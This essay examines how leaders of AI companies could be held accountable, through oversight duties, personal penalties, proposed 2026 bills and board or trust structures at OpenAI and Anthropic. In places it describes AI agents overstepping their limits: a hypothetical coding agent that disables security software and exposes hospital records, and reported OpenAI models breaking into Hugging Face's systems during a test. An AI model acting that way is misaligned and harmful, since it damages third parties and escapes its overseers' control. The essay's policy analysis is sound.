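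The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and accused him of committing some of it himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that a board meets only a few times a year and depends on full-time executives for information. Officers therefore have to gather information about their own areas and either deal with warnings or report them upward. Their duty is narrower outside those areas, but they cannot ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* that a chief executive's duty covers the whole company.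 At an AI developer, the head of safety would have to report a dangerous test result, and the chief executive would have to make sure that such reports could get through.

Shareholders rarely win these cases. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a judicial description of the oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show that the director or officer acted in bad faith by knowingly neglecting the duty. Gross negligence is not enough, even though in Delaware company law it means something close to recklessness. Judges don't want to punish people for honest business decisions that turned out badly. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and *Stone v. Ritter* classed a bad-faith failure of oversight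 as disloyalty. A director can therefore avoid damages for the kind of neglect that might send a general to prison.

The McDonald's directors benefited from this rule. They knew about the harassment, but they had worked with managers to hire consultants, revise policies and introduce training. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against them in March 2023, explaining that even a grossly negligent response would not by itself have shown bad faith.

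Directors and officers owe this duty to the company, not to the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. To sue without the board's approval, shareholders must show that the board could not judge the matter impartially or that it wrongly refused to sue. Fairhurst's case established that officers owe this duty, but the Delaware Court of Chancery eventually dismissed the claim against him under these rules. The Blue Bell case was about shareholders' losses from the recall and shutdown, so the families of the people who died would have needed a different kind of lawsuit.

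Delaware judges have also been more willing to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk. In 2009, for example, they dismissed oversight claims over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. This could matter a good deal for AI because a developer may release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

### A warning that stops two levels down

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new coding agent sometimes switches off security software that gets in its way. The team recommends delaying the release, but the director of testing, who is two levels below the chief executive, thinks the problem is rare and does not pass the report on. The chief executive approves the release. Months later the agent switches off a hospital's security software, and criminals steal the patients' records.

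Whether the chief executive is responsible depends on the standard applied and on why the report went no further. In one version, the company has no rule for passing such warnings up, and the chief executive never asks about them. In another, the chief executive has told managers not to raise problems that could delay the launch. In a third, the company has a reporting system that usually works, and the chief executive asks about open safety problems before the release, but the director hides the report.

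| Standard | No system and no questions | Managers told to keep problems away | Good system, but the director hid the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Conscious disregard | Not responsible | Arguable | Not responsible |
| "Should have known" | Responsible if the neglect was gross | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Strict liability | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |

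The arguable case depends on what counts as disregarding information. The chief executive never received anything that clearly pointed to this danger, so he or she seems not to be responsible under the wording of Article 28. But many courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it. In Delaware, consciously refusing to set up a reporting system is bad faith, so the company might have a claim against this chief executive. It might have a claim even in the first version, if the chief executive knew that the company needed a system and chose not to create one.

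Under "should have known", it matters that someone had already written the report, because a single question at the release meeting would probably have brought it out. If the director would have lied in reply, the chief executive still neglected a duty by not asking, but asking would not have prevented the harm. If the safety team had never found the problem, responsibility would depend on whether the chief executive had given the team enough time and staff to look for it.

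Strict liability avoids these inquiries, so it is a sensible way to make the company compensate the hospital. It is much harsher on the chief executive personally, who would be liable even after doing everything right. The American responsible corporate officer doctrine comes close to this for some offences. Of the four standards, only "should have known" clearly separates a leader who never asked from one who was deceived by a subordinate. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to prove what would have happened if the leader had asked.

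### Keeping records of safety decisions

Most of that evidence is inside the company, if it exists at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers keep thorough safety records throughout development. Before training a model, a developer would write down its expected abilities and possible risks. During training and testing, staff would record unexpected abilities, the safeguards they tried and their reasons for accepting any remaining risk. Each major release would have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The proposal draws on aviation, where makers of aircraft software must document their work so that regulators can audit it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes some similar record-keeping.

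Records of this kind could show whether a warning reached the chief executive and help a court decide what a careful company would have done. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. An AI company therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

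Kierans and colleagues think courts could use voluntary guidance in the same way, particularly the risk management framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its companion guide for generative AI suggests having a plan to halt development or use of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues infer that many developers were probably already breaching a duty of care, since they had published no such plan. That inference seems too quick, because companies may apply the framework as suits their needs, and the paper acknowledges that a company may have a plan it has not published.

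Good records let a careful developer prove that it took a danger seriously, but a careless developer has a reason to write down as little as possible. A proposed European law on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. A similar presumption could apply to leaders in civil cases. If a company kept no record of who saw a safety report, the chief executive would have to show that he or she had made a proper effort to find out about the danger. This would be unfair in a criminal trial, where the prosecution should have to prove guilt.

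### Rewarding paperwork

Leaders held to this standard might produce documents instead of looking for dangers. A company could hold a safety meeting every month, keep perfect minutes and never change a decision. Delaware law is quite vulnerable to this objection. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court dismissed the oversight claim because the company had some controls, and held that shareholders could not sue merely because those controls had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the board seemed to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety, so a board with a poor system might have won.

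Paperwork can also hide danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that serious safety problems persisted behind formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Something similar could happen with AI-written code, because a record of the silent approvals that He and colleagues found would not show whether anyone had read the code carefully.

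The objection is mainly a reason to judge reporting systems by whether they work. A leader who knows that a system is useless has not seriously tried to find out about problems. A court can check whether earlier warnings reached the chief executive, whether any of them delayed a release, and what happened to the careers of the people who raised them. An inspector could also send a test warning through the company and see how far it gets.

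Hindsight is harder to deal with. After a disaster, the one report that predicted it looks like an obvious warning, but at the time it may have been one of several hundred, most of them about dangers that never materialised. Judges would need to see the other reports too. And if staff pass every concern up to protect themselves, the chief executive will receive more than anyone can read and will have to choose what to look at. He or she can fairly be blamed for choosing badly, for instance by reading the sales forecasts and leaving the safety team's unresolved objections to an assistant.

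## The view that leaders should face personal penalties

When a product does harm, the company that made it usually pays the damages and fines, and the people who run the company seldom lose anything of their own. Delaware's duty of oversight hardly changes this, because shareholders who sue under it rarely win, and any money they recover goes to the company. In 2026 several writers and politicians proposed penalties that would put AI company leaders' own money, careers or freedom at risk.

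In an article for Common Dreams, the economist Dean Baker argues for imprisoning leaders of AI companies. He compares them to drunk drivers, whom courts jail for taking a known risk. He argues that AI executives know better than anyone that their product is dangerous, but continue without proper safeguards because they expect to make a lot of money. Baker focuses on disasters smaller than human extinction. An AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify the trial data for a useless drug, or wreck a bank's records. Each is very unlikely, but there may be millions of such possibilities, so he expects one to happen fairly soon.

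Baker writes mainly about punishing executives after a disaster, but the analogy to drunk driving supports a tougher rule, because drunk driving is a crime even when the driver gets home safely. The analogy is weaker on what should count as an offense. Drivers can look up the legal limit for alcohol, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing makes a frontier model safe enough to release.

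Giorgos Tsetis makes a more limited proposal in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the question. He thinks personal liability would help these companies by making the public trust them. He complains that an executive can make billions from a risky decision while the company pays for the mistakes, often with a fine that is tiny compared with the company's value. At Nutrafol, he says, the fear of personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist and make sure that bad news reached him early.

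Tsetis would punish only leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His evidence that liability works is weak, because it is one founder's memory of his own good behaviour, but his list is a useful start. Underfunding is the hardest item to turn into law, because a court would have to decide how much money a safety team needs.

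### When a company cannot lose enough

Making the company pay for harm may not deter it enough, even if the courts work perfectly. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Other people bear the remaining $9 billion.

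If further tests cost $3 billion and removed the danger completely, they would be well worth it for society, which would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. But a company that considered only its own money would skip them, because they would save it only $1 billion. A larger fine would make no difference, since the company cannot pay more than everything it has. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, though insurers can go bankrupt too. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has money.

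The harm of going to prison does not depend on what the company is worth, but the threat may still be weak if it applies only after a catastrophe. A founder who owns a tenth of the $1 trillion company, for example, already faces a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. If skipping the tests raises the company's value by just 1%, the founder gains $1 billion. Someone who accepts that bet might well accept a 0.1% chance of prison too.

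The threat is much stronger if the offence is releasing the model without the tests. The founder's chance of punishment then depends on how often inspectors check, and they can check every release. Drunk-driving laws work this way, and the approach seems better for very rare and very large harms.

A large developer can pay in full for ordinary harms, such as the loss of one hospital's records, so the $10 trillion example isn't relevant here. Tsetis's complaint still applies, because the executive who took the risk may keep the bonus while shareholders pay. Shareholders could partly solve this themselves with contracts that let the company reclaim executives' pay after a serious failure.

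### Strict liability

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that Weil also argues that developers of frontier AI should face strict liability. The law already treats some activities this way. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its owner must pay, however strong the cage was. American courts extend the rule to uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Frontier AI counts as uncommon only if courts look at who trains the models, because a great many people use them.

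Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for hidden dangers, since it must pay for the harm they cause whether or not it knew about them. But normally only the company is liable, so the payment can't exceed what the company owns.

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for damages but opposes it for serious crimes, because a conviction would lose much of its meaning if courts convicted companies that could prove they had done everything right. He also worries about discouraging useful work. Society loses little if strict rules deter some companies from moving nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose, but AI has a much wider range of benefits.

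### Officers who could have prevented it

American food and drug law comes closer to what Baker wants. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. The company shipped some that were adulterated or mislabelled, and a jury convicted Dotterweich personally, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943. That decision began the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a court can convict an officer of an offence the officer had the authority to prevent.

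The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. They later found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him again, and found more when they went back. Park said he had given the job to subordinates he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that executives who choose to run a food business must look for violations as well as correct them, and that the first warning had given Park reason to doubt the people he relied on.

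An officer can offer evidence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. The prosecution then has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it. This makes the doctrine a little milder than pure strict liability. It suits AI leaders quite well, because liability depends on what they could have done, and a chief executive can nearly always delay a release.

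The doctrine applies only where there is an underlying offence. Congress has made it a crime to sell contaminated food, but not to release a dangerous model. In another article for Common Dreams, Les Leopold describes the resulting gap in the federal law against hacking, which punishes people who intentionally break into computers. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, prosecutors could not charge the software, and it was unclear whether they could charge anyone.

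How legislators define a new offence would largely decide whether leaders can defend themselves by saying they were powerless to prevent it. A chief executive charged with running a company whose model hacked someone could argue that no known method makes a model completely reliable, but that argument would not excuse releasing a model without a required test.

Slabe would fill the gap with an offence for companies. He models it on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and the company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe places this second burden on the company because it holds most of the evidence. That seems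 fair for a corporation, but it would be harder to justify for an individual who could go to prison.

California's AB 316 deals with a smaller part of the problem. Leopold explains that it applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the fault. A developer can therefore still use much of Matthias's argument. AB 316 also creates no new claim against executives, so it mainly stops companies from using a bad defence.

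### Personal penalties in bills before Congress

Three bills from 2026 could send people to prison, for very different conduct.

The narrowest penalty is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violates such an order, or willfully directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The provision on directing others clearly covers a chief executive who tells engineers to keep a forbidden model running. For most other breaches, such as failing to publish a safety framework, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists only civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day.

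The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would allow punishment without a prior government order. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". The standard is close to "should have known", but the duty falls on developers, which are normally companies. To convict a chief executive, prosecutors would probably have to show that the executive took part in the failure, or persuade a court to apply something like the *Park* doctrine.

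Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* quotes a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition is a poor basis for a long prison sentence, because experts could honestly disagree about whether a company's existing model already meets it.

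Other bills target companies. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would use civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Hawley's GUARD Act, which a Senate committee passed unanimously in April, has criminal penalties, but they apply to companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

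### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from nineteenth-century banking. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. States there had passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law took effect. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore have very different amounts of family wealth at risk, depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, were more likely to keep renewing bad loans, and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was largest where the wives were rich. The study found no sign that limiting bankers' liability increased investment in their counties.

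This is fairly good evidence that leaders take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. It applies best to AI harms that are common and modest. Bankers see loans go bad every year, whereas the leader of an AI company may never see a catastrophe and may not believe one will happen. A banker's family wealth could also cover a meaningful part of a small bank's losses, but no founder's fortune could cover a meaningful part of a $10 trillion disaster.

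Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a modern attempt to do something similar. It began in 2016 for banks and later spread to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. That result is somewhat doubtful because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

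Penalties under the regime have been rare and small. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A 2023 case is closer to AI. The bank TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure the supplier was ready. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. A hospital manager who installs an AI system relying on the supplier's assurances could be in much the same position as Abarca. The written statements would be easy to copy, but someone has to check them. British financial regulators also approve senior managers before they start work, but American AI companies have no comparable supervisor.

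The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports. Someone who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A related order in the summer of 2002 required the leaders of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, and researchers have used it to test whether investors valued such promises. Beverly Hirtle studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their share prices rose when their leaders certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied companies more generally and found no unusual reaction. Investors may have learned something from the certifications about banks, whose accounts are hard to read, but little about other companies. Share prices reflect what investors believe, so they are only indirect evidence about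 fraud.

The first big trial under the act ended in 2005 with the acquittal of Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth. The company had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him. A signature shows that an executive vouched for a statement, but prosecutors still have to prove that he or she knew it was false.

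California legislators have considered a similar certificate for AI. An early draft of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, would have required a senior technology executive to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Legislators removed the perjury clause before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. No rules define a safe model in as much detail as accounting rules define a false financial report, so a certificate would work better if it covered plain facts, such as whether the company ran every test that its safety framework requires and gave regulators all the results.

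Food cases show that convictions are much easier to win when prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg caused a national salmonella outbreak. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, although investigators had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016. Prosecutors first charged Paul Kruse, who ran Blue Bell during its listeria outbreak, with conspiring to hide the contamination from customers, but in 2022 the jury could not agree on a verdict. The next year he pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that did not require proof of intent and paid a $100,000 fine.

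Legislators who want penalties for AI leaders face the same choice. They can require knowledge for the offence, which makes a long sentence fair but means convictions will be rare, or they can drop that requirement, which makes convictions easier to get but means the penalties should be light. These cases show what courts are willing to do, but they are too few to show whether the threat of prosecution has made food safer.

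### Hiding problems and choosing scapegoats

Personal penalties could make leaders hide dangers or avoid finding them. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that governing frontier AI only through liability after harm occurs is partly perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. If an executive's guilt depends on knowing about a danger, reading a bad test result puts them at legal risk. Tsetis, by contrast, predicts that executives who fear penalties will demand bad news early. Either prediction could be right, depending on whether the law also punishes executives who fail to look for dangers.

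Ramakrishnan's main answer is to regulate before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. Lawmakers could also reward early reports. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect an AI executive who reports a near miss within days, while leaving one who conceals it exposed to the full penalty.

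Personal penalties would also give a company more reason to make a safety officer its "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. The HealthSouth case shows that subordinates can be convicted while the person at the top goes free. The *Park* defence, that the accused was powerless to prevent the harm, would give some protection to a safety officer who could not block the release. Regulators could add to that protection by asking in advance whether the person named as responsible can actually stop a launch.

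Baker fears that the Trump administration's Justice Department might open a case against an AI company in order to be paid for dropping it, so he looks to the states instead. But a vague criminal law would give the same power to any state prosecutor who wanted money, publicity or influence over a company, which is a good reason to define the offences narrowly.

### Who pays, and who takes the job

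Executives' penalties may be paid by someone else. Insurers paid for the Boeing directors' settlement, and Delaware lets companies reimburse officers for fines if they acted in good faith and had no reason to think they were breaking the law. An executive convicted without fault would often qualify for reimbursement. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay or insure their managers' fines, and American legislators could do the same for AI. Even then, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly affect a founder with $100 billion. Prison terms and bans from the industry matter more because they can't be transferred to an insurer.

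Personal penalties might also drive away the people best suited to the job. Naaraayanan and Nielsen found in 2021 that personal liability for corporate wrongdoing in India deterred people from serving as independent directors. Independent directors are usually part-time and modestly paid, so they have less reason to stay than the head of a frontier developer. High pay might keep enough candidates interested, but not necessarily the careful ones. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has little fear of a penalty that applies only after a disaster, and may be the first to take the post.

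Personal penalties would do the least damage when applied to offences that a careful person can be sure of not committing, such as lying to a regulator, defying an emergency order or skipping a required test. A general crime of releasing an unsafe model doesn't fit that description, at least until people agree on what counts as safe. Until then, civil liability for the company is a better way to deal with honest misjudgements.

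## The view that a leader must be open to removal and overruling

Another view is that someone else should have the power to overrule a chief executive before a model does any harm, and to replace one who keeps deciding badly. A chief executive can obey every law, ask all the right questions and still be wrong about whether a model is safe to release. Penalties do little to prevent an honest mistake, because the person making it doesn't realize it is a mistake.

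Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument about himself at a conference in June 2023. He said the world shouldn't trust him, because nobody should trust any one person with technology this powerful. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him that November, and he returned to the job five days later.

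### Why good character is not enough

Food safety does not rely on chief executives' concern about salmonella, as Freese points out in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character* (2026). AI safeguards should likewise remain in place if a cautious founder leaves, has a change of heart or gives in to investors. Outsiders also have no good way to tell a sincere leader from one who is good at sounding sincere. Even a sincere leader stands to gain a great deal from a release, and so is badly placed to judge whether it is safe.

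The argument is especially useful for systems that nobody fully understands. A chief executive may not know what a model will do, but can easily find out whether anyone else is able to stop its release and whether that person sees the bad test results. Not understanding the model is therefore a poor excuse for having no working checks. This duty requires the chief executive not only to have a board but also to tell it things it will not like, resist filling it with friends, and let people who object keep their jobs.

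Reviewing a frontier model is harder than Freese's comparison with food suggests. A warehouse inspector can recognise rodent droppings, but a committee reviewing a model has to use its judgement, so the character of its members matters too. Relying on several people is safer than relying on one only if they are likely to make different mistakes, and a committee of people who admire the chief executive would probably make the same mistakes.

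### The board that fired Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023. Its board had six members: Altman, two other founders who worked at the company, and three outsiders. On November 17 the outsiders and Ilya Sutskever, a founder and the chief scientist, dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this made it hard for them to do their job, but they gave no examples.

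The following year, Helen Toner, one of the outsiders on the board, said it had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, went to trial in 2026. Courthouse News reported that jurors watched recorded testimony from former directors who had been worried about how the company handled safety. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The court never decided whether this had happened, but David Schizer, who testified as an expert on how nonprofits should behave, said a board could not accept such conduct if it had, according to Piedmont Exedra.

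The dismissal failed because the board had little power beyond its legal right to remove Altman. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless he came back. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered to hire them. Many of the employees were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on OpenAI surviving. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned on November 22, and three of the directors who had voted to remove him, Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Fortune (2024) quotes Altman as saying "The board did that" in January 2024, when he looked back on his earlier remark that the board could fire him.

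The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its research or its finances. They also criticised the old board for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board had not expected the company to fall into chaos.

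Directors cannot oversee safety if they do not believe what the chief executive tells them, even if no particular product worries them. If Toner's account is right, the breakdown of trust was therefore a safety problem, even though the summary seems to clear Altman of endangering anyone. The full report is not public, so outsiders can't compare her examples with the evidence the lawyers saw.

The board had explained so little about the dismissal that the employees could hardly judge it. They may still have been right to oppose it, and some people think they saved the company from a reckless board. A board that wants a dismissal to last needs evidence it can show people, a successor who is ready to start, and some idea of how the staff and main investors will react. It also needs a milder power than dismissal. Directors will hesitate to fire a chief executive over one risky release, but they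 might readily order a month's delay if they could.

### Who can say no at four companies

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments that include keeping the nonprofit in control. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. At Meta and xAI the founder has much more control.

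| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who else can stop a release | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Company staff. The committee's chair can also attend the company's board meetings |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | The board | Company staff |
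| Meta | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg can replace | The board, if Zuckerberg lets it | Staff who answer to Zuckerberg |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX, its parent company, where Elon Musk dominates the voting | The same board, with the same difficulty | Staff who answer to Musk |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power of any of these bodies to overrule a chief executive. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets it halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity,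 and not shareholders' financial interests. This is unusual because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, so that at least one person overseeing safety has no duties to shareholders. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive. This access is valuable, but it would not help with a warning that stops two levels below the chief executive, because the directors would not receive it either.

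### The committee's record

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

The two formal delays answer at least part of an earlier criticism. When OpenAI announced the new structure, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 was surely some evidence, though it hardly showed that the control could last. The delays are better evidence that the control works, but Kolter did not say how long they lasted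 or what the committee was worried about. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. A delay of several months while a rival takes OpenAI's customers would be a much harder test.

The committee also has little independence from the company it oversees. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but nearly all the people who would vote on a removal are those same directors. OpenAI had promised that a second person would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet named one, and that the two directors it had added in July had joined both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI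 customers. The overlap makes it easier for the nonprofit's directors to learn what the company is doing, but harder for them to disagree with it, because they would be objecting to decisions they made as the company's directors.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff. Without staff, they have to rely on what the company's employees choose to prepare for them. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether employees told the committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The members could probably get help if they asked. Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff, the nonprofit's directors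 are partly to blame.

They may not see this oversight as the nonprofit's main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. Still, his answer fits badly with the promises OpenAI had made.

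### Outsiders who want a leader removed

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under an agreement with California's attorney general, members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its right to appoint the company's directors, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes about the agreement. The attorneys general are a forum by Bovens's definition, because they can ask questions and go to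 court over the answers.

Musk tried to go further in 2024, when he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning its charitable mission and profiting from it. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, but left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused him control. He asked the court to remove both men, break up the for-profit business and send up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and was now trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, which he had since started. Much of the trial became an argument about whether Musk or Altman was less trustworthy with AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes.

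The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and threw out the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and Musk's lawyer promised to appeal. The verdict left open whether Altman had betrayed the mission, so neither side can fairly cite it as proof. But the case suggests that lawsuits are a poor way to remove the leader of an AI company. It took about two years to reach a jury, during which OpenAI released many models, and Musk was a rival with his own reasons for wanting Altman gone. A regulator or a board would be better suited to decide whether a leader should stay.

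### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic, the trustees have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and the trust is set up to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Their special class of shares entitles them to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

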